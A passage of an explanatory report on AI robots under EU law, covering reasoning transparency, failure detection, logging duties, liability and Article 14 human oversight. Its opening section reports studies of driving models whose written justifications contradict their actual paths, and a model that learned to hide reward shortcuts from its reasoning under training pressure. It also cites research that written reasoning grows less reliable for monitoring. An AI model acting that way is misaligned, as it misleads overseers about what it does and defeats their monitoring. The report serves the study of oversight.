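The text can also match the movement much less closely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studied driving models that write a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre before they compute a path. The researchers checked the outputs for five kinds of consistency, such as whether the description matched the image and whether the path matched the justification. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, between 25% and 61% of the outputs passed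 all five checks, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did the checking. On a sample of 100 outputs, it agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

The text was usually coherent, since the manoeuvre followed from the written justification in at least 95% of cases for every model. But the path fitted the justification in only 38% to 71% of cases. In one test, the researchers added a cyclist to a road scene. One model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Another, Alpamayo 1.5, wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. An overseer who read only the text would have seen no reason to step in.

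Foutter and colleagues trained their best model with an extra reward for consistency between its text and its path. On 66 scenes with artificial hazards, both text and path responded properly in about five (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. These numbers are too small to show that the training helped with rare hazards. The gain in consistency on ordinary scenes is based on far more data. But the researchers acknowledge that even perfectly consistent text may not be faithful, because a model can compute its path in some other way and still produce matching text.

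Training that acts directly on what a model writes also carries the risk that the model will take shortcuts, or ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly, and not mention them. Google observed this in a language model, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate the effect of such training, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. Talk of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

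Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%, so the model was not taking fewer of them. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google took as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Google did not study a robot, but a robot maker who penalised alarming sentences could likewise get calmer text without changing the robot's movements. The consistency reward in the driving study is safer in this respect because it compares the text with the path, though a model might still learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring program.

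Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that language models with better initial training can reason more without writing anything down. The researchers expect written reasoning to become less reliable for monitoring as models grow more capable. Developers build vision-language-action models on language models of this kind, so robots may well have the same problem.

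Speed can also make a robot's written reasoning less faithful and harder to read. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measures faithfulness by forcing a model to act after only part of its reasoning and recording how much the action changes. If the action stays the same, the remaining reasoning made no difference. A faster version, which writes its reasoning while the robot is moving, generally scored lower, probably because the text lagged behind the situation. At 20 actions a second, DeepThinkVLA would write a new paragraph every half second, too fast for anyone to read. A usable display would show a short line such as "moving box A to reach box B" and change it only when the goal changes.

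The display could also warn the operator when the text and the movement disagree. *Do What You Say* (2025) proposes checking, while the robot is running, whether the model's actions would achieve its written plan. Such a check would have detected the problem with the car whose written plan was to speed up, but it could not detect a plan that matches the movement and omits the real reason for it.

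### When a robot should ask for help

Sometimes the most useful thing a robot can communicate is that it does not know what to do. The difficulty lies in deciding when. A robot that asks about every box is a nuisance, and one that relies on a model's own confidence may act when it should have asked. KnowNo, a method that researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind published in 2023, addresses this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. It works in four steps:

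1. Engineers collect n past requests for which they know the right action. For each one they record the score 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right action.
2. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For each new request, the program keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q.
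4. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

Take 19 past requests and an error rate of 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.75, the program keeps actions with a probability of at least 0.25. With an error rate of 5%, the position is 19. If the 19th score is 0.92, the program keeps everything from 0.08 upwards. Now the operator asks the warehouse robot for "the blue box", and there are two:

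| Possible action | Model's probability | Kept at 10% error rate | Kept at 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the large blue box | 0.48 | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch the small blue box | 0.37 | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch the turquoise box | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| None of these | 0.05 | No | No |

At the 10% error rate, the robot asks whether the operator means the large box or the small one. At 5%, it also offers the turquoise one. The lower error rate leads to longer and more frequent questions. If the operator had asked for "the large blue box" and the model had given that action a probability of 0.95, the robot would have fetched it without asking at either setting.

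The operator can easily understand the question and act on it immediately. The mathematics guarantees that the set will contain the right action for at least 90% of requests on average, provided new requests resemble past ones. It does not guarantee 90% for each kind of request, so the robot could be wrong about turquoise boxes nearly every time. The guarantee also no longer holds if the warehouse starts to stock goods that the engineers did not include among the past requests.

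The number of past requests limits how low an error rate the maker can promise. With 19 requests, any rate below 5% would require a 20th score, which does not exist, so the program would have to keep every action and always ask. A rate of 0.1% would require at least 999 requests.

### Detecting failures during a task

Once the arm is moving, the robot needs to detect when a task is going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for vision-language-action models that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes when turning images into movement. In failed attempts at quite different tasks, these numbers drifted into the same region, which the paper calls a "failure zone". A small neural network converts them into a failure score at each step. The researchers had to label each training attempt only as a success or a failure, and the network takes less than a millisecond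 to run per step.

The alarm threshold also comes from conformal prediction. The researchers recorded the score throughout successful attempts and, for each moment, set a limit that successful attempts rarely exceed. When the score crosses the limit, the robot can stop or a person can take over.

In simulation, the better of the detector's two versions scored an average of 78 out of 100 on tasks it had not trained on. This means if someone picked one failed and one successful attempt at random, the failed one would have the higher failure score about 78% of the time. Guessing would score 50, and the best alternative method scored 74. The researchers also tested the detector on a real arm, using 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each, and left three of the tasks out of training. The same version did best in these tests too.

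The guarantee behind the threshold limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would meet it. At a rate of 5%, a robot that makes 1,000 successful picks a day could raise up to about 50 false alarms a day. Measuring how many dropped boxes it would miss requires tests with real failures. Because the researchers set the threshold using familiar tasks, even the limit on false alarms may not hold for new ones.

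The timing of an alarm matters as much as its accuracy. In one of the real-robot examples in *SAFE*, the alarm came after the object had slipped from the gripper, too late to protect anyone standing underneath. *FailureSpot* therefore evaluates a detector moment by moment and compares the time of the alarm with the time the failure began. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either one fires. This catches failures that a single detector would miss, but it also produces the false alarms of both unless the engineers set stricter thresholds.

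According to the overview in *VLA-Scope* (2026), the detector FAIL-Detect looks for situations unlike those in successful attempts, while another, Sentinel, checks whether the robot's successive actions are consistent and has a vision-language model assess its progress. Unfamiliarity is a poor sign of failure for general-purpose robots, because a new kind of box looks unfamiliar even when the robot handles it well. *VLA-Scope* uses a simple formula that adds up contributions from the robot's actions and its internal activations, so engineers can see how much each contributed to a warning. This is less helpful to an operator who has only a second to react.

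None of these detectors is nearly as reliable as makers need a safety controller to be. They also predict whether a task will fail, which is different from whether someone will get hurt, since a robot can place a box correctly and still hit a worker on the way. If a maker relies on such a detector to stop the arm before a box falls on someone, the detector becomes a safety component under the AI Act.

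An alarm is more useful if it comes with a reason, but current methods can identify the cause only for familiar tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a detector could identify the type of failure on a real robot, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. The detector was right 54% to 57% of the time on tasks it had trained on and 13% to 22% of the time on new ones, depending on how the researchers had labelled the training data. An operator who reads "gripper slipped" when the camera is dirty will check the wrong part, so on a new task the screen should show only that something is wrong.

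## Traceability: what must be recorded and what a record can prove

If a robot's alarm cannot identify the cause of a failure, people have to work it out from records. Article 12 of the AI Act will require such records. Like Article 13, it will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. For warehouse robots, the Machinery Regulation's recording rules apply from January 2027, and a counterpart to Article 12 is due by August 2028.

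### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what a system did, in which version, and on what inputs. The logs must cover events relevant to three tasks:

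- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, for instance when a surgical robot starts to press harder on tissue after an update
- monitoring by the provider after the sale
- monitoring by the deployer during use

The Act lists specific log entries only for remote biometric identification. A patrol robot that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist must log when each use began and ended, which database it searched, which images led to a match, and who verified the results. Providers of other robots must work out for themselves what to log.

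Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow" recording, but it does not say that anyone must switch the recording on. A hospital that turned it off to save disk space would breach Article 26 if the provider's instructions said to leave it on, so a careful provider will include that instruction.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change this minimum. Spain's AI supervisory agency reproduces both articles in a non-binding guide to record-keeping (AESIA, 2025). Six months is probably too short for a surgical robot, because a patient may discover nerve damage long after an operation.

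### Monitoring and incident reports

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Where relevant, the analysis must include interactions with other AI systems. Because the article states only that deployers "may" provide the data, a provider that wants a hospital's logs should secure access to them in the contract. The European Union's July amendment gives the Commission until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk requirements apply, to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template.

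Article 73 covers serious incidents, which are incidents or malfunctions that lead to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The limit is 10 days if someone dies, and two days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that is still investigating may send an incomplete report first.

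Under Article 26 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must "immediately" inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on incident reports interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

Few robot injuries will lead to a report directly under Article 73. The article does not apply directly to machinery, although the Commission must reflect it in the new machinery rules. For medical devices, it covers only breaches of fundamental-rights rules, because medical device law has its own system for reporting injuries. The clearest remaining case is a toy, such as a ride-on robot with a steering fault that breaks a child's leg. The parents are not deployers and have no duty to report the accident, so the provider may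 learn of it late.

Near misses do not count as serious incidents because nobody is harmed. This is a weakness, since a detector that fails to detect kneeling people may cause dozens of near misses before the first injury. Deployers under the Act must still warn the provider of risks, but a warehouse firm has no such duty for its person detector.

After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first informing the authorities. For a learned policy, this should rule out retraining the only copy or resetting the robot to see whether the fault goes away. A robot that adjusts its own parameters overnight could destroy the evidence, so its maker needs a way to freeze the model and save a copy as soon as an accident happens.

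### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Point 1.2.1 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation contains two recording rules. The first, which applies to all machinery with a control system, requires a "tracing log" of data about interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on sale or into service. The log must be "enabled for five years after such upload".

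The Regulation does not define "intervention", but the rule probably covers a technician who changes the detector's settings and not an operator who stops the arm. Although pressing the stop button is an intervention in the ordinary sense, the neighbouring point 1.1.9 uses the word for someone accessing or changing software, and the five-year period starts with an upload. Point 1.1.9 also requires the machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and to collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

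The second rule in point 1.2.1 applies only to machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Its control system must record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for one year after collection. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen models, the maker of a robot with a frozen person detector has to record which version was running but not what it detected. The picking policy is outside this rule on either reading, because it performs no safety function.

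| | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Machinery Regulation: software log | Machinery Regulation: decision data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Interventions and versions of safety software | Safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems |
| **Period** | At least six months | Five years after upload | One year after collection |
| **Purpose** | Traceability | Proving conformity to an authority | Proving conformity to an authority |
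| **Robots** | Surgical, toy, worker-ranking and emotion-reading robots with high-risk AI | All machinery with a control system | Self-evolving machinery |
| **From** | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 20 January 2027 | 20 January 2027 |

Both machinery rules require the records "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity after a reasoned request from a national authority. The rules do not give an injured worker the right to see the records, nor do they oblige the manufacturer to learn from them.

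The AI requirements due in August 2028 may also cover a frozen detector that a supplier sells separately, so the Commission will have to decide whether the detector's logs must be kept for six months, a year or longer.

### How makers choose what to log

Two draft standards deal with this choice, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how they fit together. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation and had reached its final draft stage by June 2026. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects that work to the AI Act and would create the presumption of conformity.

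An earlier draft of the international standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes events as occurrences linked to a specific moment, such as a prediction, an error or a user's action. A log entry can contain the event's time, source, type, data and severity. Logs may also contain continuous data, such as a robot's joint angle recorded 100 times a second.

The draft bases the choice of events on risk. The maker determines which events the system needs to detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. The technical documentation must justify the criteria and the accuracy of the timestamps, and state what happens if the log's memory fills up. The maker has to choose whether a robot then overwrites its oldest entries or stops working.

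AESIA suggests that the provider start by going through its measures against each risk and deciding which ones need a record as evidence. In the warehouse, one measure is that the arm slows when the aisle gate opens, so the maker logs the gate and the arm's speed. Another is the instruction to press "pause" before kneeling. If the log shows three pauses in a week but a sample of the video shows 40 people kneeling, the instruction is not working.

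Makers will not get the list of events to log right the first time because, as the introduction to the ISO/IEC draft states, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". CEN and CENELEC's prEN 18229-1 includes a clause on continually reassessing that list. This draft groups events by the purposes in Article 12, with separate clauses for hazardous situations, potential substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring and the deployer's monitoring. Like the transparency draft, it is not specific to any sector, so robot makers will have to work out for themselves which data to record, such as joint angles and stop signals.

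### A log for the warehouse robot

A useful log for the warehouse robot would contain the following:

| Entry | Content | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Identifiers for the software and parameters of the policy, detector and safety controller | To test the same models later |
| Inputs | Camera images, joint angles, light level, aisle gate, task | To reconstruct the scene |
| Detector output | Person score for each image, stop threshold | To separate a missed person from a late stop |
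| Commanded action | Movement targets from the policy | To identify what the policy chose |
| Executed action | Measured position, speed and force | To find motor, brake or gripper faults |
| Safety stops | Times of the signal, the stop command and standstill | To measure the delay at each step |
| Human interventions | Button or override, time, reason, role of the person | To learn when people had to step in |
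| Displayed signals | Floor beam and warning lights | To check what people could have known |

The log should record commanded and executed actions separately. If the policy commanded a movement to the left and the arm went right, retraining the policy would not help. AESIA's example of an AI system that delivers insulin similarly logs the dose and the patient's blood glucose before and after it.

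The entries also need a common clock. Suppose the detector recognises a person 0.05 seconds before the arm stops. If the camera computer's clock is 0.1 seconds ahead of the safety controller's, the detection will appear to have come after the stop.

Numerical data takes up little space. Suppose the robot records 60 channels, such as joint angles and forces, 100 times a second at 4 bytes per value:

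60 × 100 × 4 bytes = 24,000 bytes per second, or about 2 GB a day

Six months of this data fits on an ordinary hard disk. Video needs far more space. Three cameras at 4 Mbit/s each produce 12 Mbit/s, or 1.5 MB per second:

1.5 MB × 86,400 seconds ≈ 130 GB a day, or about 24 TB in six months

A warehouse with 20 robots would need nearly 500 TB of storage. The maker could instead save only the 30 seconds before and after each notable event. With 200 events a day, each robot would record 18 GB a day, or about 3.3 TB in six months.

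This saving has a serious drawback, because the detector's worst failures trigger no event. If it misses a kneeling worker and the arm passes close by, the robot does not save the video. The maker can reduce this problem by keeping the last 24 hours of video in a buffer, giving workers a button to report a near miss, and saving some clips at random.

The maker also has to keep the models. A policy the size of OpenVLA, with seven billion parameters, takes up 14 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. Keeping four versions a year is easy, but a robot that changed all of its parameters every night would produce about 2.6 TB of models in six months.

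### Reconstructing a near miss

Suppose the arm swings towards a colleague who is kneeling to cut open a carton, and the overseer presses the emergency stop. The gripper halts 6 cm from the colleague's shoulder. The log, with invented figures, might contain these entries:

| Time after the swing began | Entry | What investigators can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Policy version 4.2 commands a swing to the conveyor, and the measured joint positions follow | The arm carried out the policy's command, so a motor fault is unlikely |
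| 0–1.60 s | Person score between 0.22 and 0.31, threshold 0.50 | The detector sent no stop signal, so the signal was not late |
| 0–1.60 s | Aisle gate open, arm at 0.25 m/s | The speed limit worked |
| 1.60 s | Emergency stop pressed | A person stepped in |
| 1.62 s | Safety controller commands a stop | The button and its wiring worked |
| 1.75 s | Arm at standstill | Stopping took 0.15 seconds |

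These entries rule out several explanations, but they do not prove that anyone was in danger. The log would show the same low person scores and button press if the aisle had been empty and someone had leaned on the button. Investigators need the video to establish that the colleague was there and that the detector therefore missed a person.

To find out why the detector missed the colleague, investigators can run the saved images through the same version of it and change one thing at a time. If the score rises from 0.28 to 0.74 when they digitally remove the carton in front of the colleague, the carton probably hid too much of the body. They may still not know why the detector performs so badly on partly hidden people. The cause may lie in the training data, which the robot does not log but the provider describes in its technical documentation.

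Such a replay works only if the maker planned for it. Video at 4 Mbit/s is heavily compressed, so the saved images differ slightly from those the detector received and may produce different scores. The log should include the original scores and, ideally, some uncompressed images. Some policies start from random noise, so repeating their movements also requires the random numbers they used. If a policy also outputs its reasoning as text, the log should include that text, but only as an output to compare with the movement.

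### When a complete log does not settle the legal question

A log can meet Article 12 and still fail to support a legal finding, according to Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. The argument concerns yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether a human was able to intervene. It runs as follows:

1. A record can answer such a question only if the answer follows from what the record contains.
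2. The answer depends on the legal category of the events and on a relation between them, such as who had authority at the time.
3. A plain log contains actions, times and permissions, but neither the categories nor the relation.
4. A plain log therefore cannot answer the question, even if nobody has tampered with it.

In the near miss, the log contains a button press at 1.60 seconds. Whether a person could intervene depends on who was on duty, whether they had the authority to stop the robot, whether they could see the arm and reach the button, and how much time they had. Only the available time can be worked out from the log and the video. At 0.25 m/s and with the measured stopping time, pressing the button up to about 1.8 seconds after the swing began would have prevented contact.

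The categories in a log also matter, because an entry such as "Emergency stop pressed" could refer to a rescue, a routine test or the end of a shift. A one-tap choice of reasons after each stop would distinguish these cases, and would also help a maker who wants to retrain the robot on people's corrections.

One can object that the argument is close to a truism, since no record can prove facts it leaves out. Courts also do not rely on logs alone. They can hear the overseer, read the shift rota and measure the distance to the button. Janssen, who writes about software agents rather than robots, acknowledges that the criterion may be trivial if real records already contain the missing information. He has designed an experiment to test it, in which three panels of experts would judge the same cases, one from a plain log, one from a log that also shows how events are connected, and one from a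 full record that adds legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would fail. He had not run the experiment when he published the paper.

A robot maker can still learn from the argument that more data of the same kind may not help. One extra field in the log would establish who was on duty, but recording joint angles 1,000 times a second would not. The argument does not apply to statistical questions, such as whether the detector misses people with dark skin more often. Answering those requires many records and a count of the people it missed.

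### Event recorders and workers' privacy

The idea of a dedicated recorder for robots goes back to 2017, when Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" modelled on the flight data recorder in aircraft. It would continuously store a robot's timestamped sensor data and internal decisions so that investigators could find out what led to an accident. Independent investigators read an aircraft's recorder, but after a robot accident the maker is often the only party able to interpret the data, and it has an interest in the result.

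EU law requires event recorders in new cars. They store data such as speed and braking from shortly before, during and after a collision, and they must not store information that identifies the car or its owner. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation require no comparable device in robots, only the logging capabilities described above.

A robot's log is harder to anonymise than a car's. Three cameras that film an aisle all day also record who works slowly, who talks to whom and who takes long breaks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the firm to have a specific purpose for this data, collect only what it needs for that purpose, and delete the data when it is no longer needed. European data protection authorities advise that keeping surveillance video for more than about 72 hours needs a stronger justification. Keeping all video for six months is therefore hard to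 defend, even though the AI Act normally requires logs to be kept for at least that long.

The maker can ease this conflict through design. If the robot overwrites ordinary video after a day or two and copies only the clips around an event into the log, the six-month period should apply only to those clips. Blurring faces protects workers and barely hinders the investigation, but replacing whole bodies with stick figures could remove the feature that confused the detector.

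Entries about human interventions need particular care because an overseer who expects a reprimand for every unnecessary stop may hesitate before a necessary one. The log can record a role or a code instead of a name, and someone other than the line manager can hold the key that links codes to names. If the firm also uses the log to score workers, the scoring software may be a high-risk system for managing workers. In Germany, the works council has a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so workers can negotiate limits on what the log records and how the firm uses it before the robot arrives.

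### Logs in court

If the overseer had been too slow and the arm had broken the colleague's shoulder, the colleague could claim compensation from the manufacturer under the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, which would be very hard without the robot's data.

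Under the Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can therefore ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so unlabelled data may not be enough. If the manufacturer does not comply with a disclosure order, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can rebut this.

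The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep safety data "exclusively" for the authorities. This word is better read as limiting why they must keep the data than as making the data secret. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), where a party to a civil case wanted a register of building-site workers that a company kept for tax inspections. The Court left disclosure possible but required the national court to weigh the workers' privacy against the need for the evidence.

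The Directive partly removes a manufacturer's incentive to record as little as possible so that it has less to disclose. A court also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and a recital applies this to products that lack the logging capabilities EU law requires. Once the new machinery rules apply, the manufacturer of a high-risk person detector could therefore be at a disadvantage in court if the detector lacks adequate logs. This logging duty probably won't apply to the picking policy. But if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can still presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant shows to be likely.

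Logs can also strengthen the manufacturer's defence if they show that the warehouse firm ran the robot in light below 150 lux, despite the warning in the instructions. But the firm may hold those logs on its own server, and the Directive's disclosure rule covers only the parties to the case. National law determines whether the colleague or the manufacturer can obtain them from the firm.

The retention periods can also end before a claimant's time to sue does. A claimant has three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. If the colleague sues after 18 months, the six-month minimum under the AI Act and the one-year period for safety decisions will both have passed. The law may then require only the five-year log of software versions, which would identify the detector but not show what it did that day. The colleague or their union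 should therefore write to both companies as soon as the accident happens, asking them to preserve the data.

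## Human oversight: what Article 14 requires

Human oversight should let a person prevent the kind of robot injury that logs help investigators explain afterwards. Article 14 of the AI Act will require such oversight from December 2027 for systems that rank workers or read emotions, and from August 2028 for high-risk AI in surgical robots and toys, the same dates as for Articles 12 and 13. A counterpart for warehouse robots is due in machinery law by August 2028.

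The Machinery Regulation has a narrower rule, which applies from 20 January 2027. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery, such as a robot that drives itself between shelves, must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor information from the machine and lets them stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The rule covers robots whether their behaviour is learned or conventionally programmed, but it does not address people's tendency to trust a machine too much.

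### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, which includes providing suitable interfaces. A surgical robot with a stop button that nobody in the operating theatre can reach would fail this requirement. Other failures are harder to prove. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests work well for documentation or cybersecurity but cannot easily address effective oversight. For example, an inspector can check that the robot has a stop button, but would need trials with surgeons to find out whether they press it in time.

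Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. Oversight is therefore needed in addition to good design. Melanie Fink, a legal scholar who wrote a commentary on Article 14, warns against using a human in the loop as an excuse to reduce other safeguards, according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026).

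Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, when this is technically feasible, or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For a surgical robot, a screen that shows the instrument's planned path would be a built-in measure, and having a second person watch the instrument would be a measure for the hospital to carry out. The Act allows either type or both, so a provider may be tempted to leave the more expensive measures to the hospital.

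Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do:

- (a) understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

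All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", but they still make Article 14 more concrete than most of the neighbouring articles. Schnitzer and colleagues classified eight of Article 14's 12 requirements as directly addressing risks specific to AI, compared with 27 of 87 across Articles 9 to 15.

Ability (b) names a particular cognitive bias, automation bias, which is unusual for a law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the causes of this bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. For example, a provider can warn about over-reliance, but the hospital using the system influences how tired the overseer is. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the bias is difficult to prove, because for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. This problem is smaller for a person detector, since video can usually show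 whether someone was there.

Paragraph 5 concerns remote biometric identification. If a patrol robot matches a passer-by's face with a watchlist, its deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

### Who does the overseeing

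Article 14 places a duty on providers. Article 26(2) adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Fink's commentary uses three similar markers of effective oversight: the overseer's authority, working environment and comprehension of the system. A nurse who understands a surgical robot but must ask the surgeon before stopping it lacks authority. Even with that authority, a nurse who has to watch three operating theatres at once is working in an environment that makes effective oversight impossible.

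*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the Act for imposing only minimal oversight obligations on deployers, although they are closest to what the system does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recounts Fink's term "liability sponge" for an overseer who takes the blame for failures they had no realistic way to prevent. If a hospital assigns someone to oversight in name only, that person may end up in this position.

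The Commission's mandate for machinery omits Article 26, which creates a drafting problem. Article 14(4) describes what a system must offer people "to whom human oversight is assigned", but a warehouse firm may not have assigned anyone. The Commission will have to specify who the robot maker should design the controls for, such as the operator or the remote supervisor.

### Oversight, control, approval and review

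People often use "human in the loop" for all kinds of human involvement, from steering a robot to reading its logs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes these roles by what happens if the person does nothing. The system may be unable to proceed without the person, or it may proceed anyway while the person can change or stop it. The paper describes an overseer as someone in the second role who has the preparation and the means to step in.

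The difference can be hard to see on a screen. Suppose the warehouse robot displays "Lift this box?" If it waits for an answer, the worker is a gate, and the robot stays still while they are away. If it lifts the box after ten seconds without an objection, the worker is a switch and provides no protection while away.

| Kind of involvement | Warehouse example | Robot acting many times a second |
|---|---|---|
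| Direct control | A worker steers the arm by remote control | Fits only if the person takes over from the policy |
| Approval | The robot asks before lifting a box marked as glass | Fits whole tasks, not single actions |
| Live oversight | An overseer watches the aisle and can stop the arm | Fits dangers that take seconds to develop |
| Review afterwards | An engineer checks the week's near misses | Fits any speed, but only prevents later accidents |
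| Limits set in advance | A manager lowers the arm's top speed | Fits any speed |

Nobody can approve each of a robot's actions. If the policy issues 20 actions a second and a pick takes 20 seconds, the robot carries out 400 actions per pick and 400,000 in a day of 1,000 picks. At one second per approval, a person would need 111 hours to approve them. Approving whole picks instead, at five seconds each, would take about 83 minutes a day. This is possible but dull, and a bored worker may approve everything. Baum and Laux argue that a person who clicks "approve" without real judgement controls whether the robot proceeds but does not oversee it.

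Approval makes more sense for rare actions that nobody can undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, which deals mainly with software, recommends confirmation before high-impact actions and suggests that the system continue any work that does not depend on the answer. A warehouse robot could leave the box of glass on its shelf, ask about it, and pick cardboard boxes while it waits.

The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. The person can do this only if there is enough time. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can adjust the braking system's sensitivity beforehand. They call this anticipatory involvement and distinguish it from ordinary design because it takes place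 while the system is in service, concerns a particular place of use, and allows the person to revise the settings after seeing how the system behaves.

### The Spanish guide and its insulin pump

The fullest official guidance on Article 14 so far is a non-binding guide from Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, revised in December 2025. For high-risk systems, AESIA usually prefers that a person validate each action, a stricter approach than most robots could follow. It is less favourable towards "human-on-the-loop" systems, which it defines as fully automated systems whose actions a person can reverse afterwards. Baum and Laux use the term more broadly, for anyone who can correct a system that runs without them, so a robot maker who uses it in technical documentation should say which meaning applies.

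AESIA's only physical example is an insulin pump. The system proposes the patient's next dose, and a doctor confirms or adjusts it based on blood values before the patient fills the pump and takes the insulin. The other worked example is software that proposes welfare payments, which an official checks one family at a time. Human approval suits both because each decision can wait for a person. A robot arm carrying a box cannot pause for approval every twentieth of a second, and AESIA accepts that approving every action is often impossible when there are very many of them.

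The guide has no separate category for a person who watches a robot live and can stop it, although this is the most obvious kind of oversight for a warehouse. It does require a way to deactivate any system immediately. For robots, this requirement needs to be read together with the "safe state" in Article 14, because a robot that loses power may drop a box it is carrying.

AESIA suggests that providers could include a "forced error" mode, which makes deliberate mistakes so that deployers can test whether overseers notice them. It would allow this mode only in test environments, because it could cause a real error in normal use. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose and the doctor has to spot it. This kind of test would also work well for robots. A warehouse firm could close an aisle, place a kneeling dummy in the arm's path, make the detector ignore it, and see whether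 the overseer presses stop.

### The draft standard on human oversight

The European draft standard prEN 18229-3 comes closer to how people oversee a robot. Like the transparency draft, it is aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market and is not specific to any sector, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. The contents list published by DIN, the German standards body, divides oversight measures into three categories:

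- **Retrospective review.** In the warehouse, an engineer could look through saved clips every week and count the people the detector missed.
- **Alert-triggered intervention.** The robot could call an overseer when its failure detector raises an alarm.
- **Continuous monitoring.** An overseer could watch the arm throughout the shift.

Alerts save the most labour, but like event-triggered video, they fail when the detector misses someone. A provider who relies on alerts therefore needs a second source, such as a floor sensor, that does not fail in the same situations.

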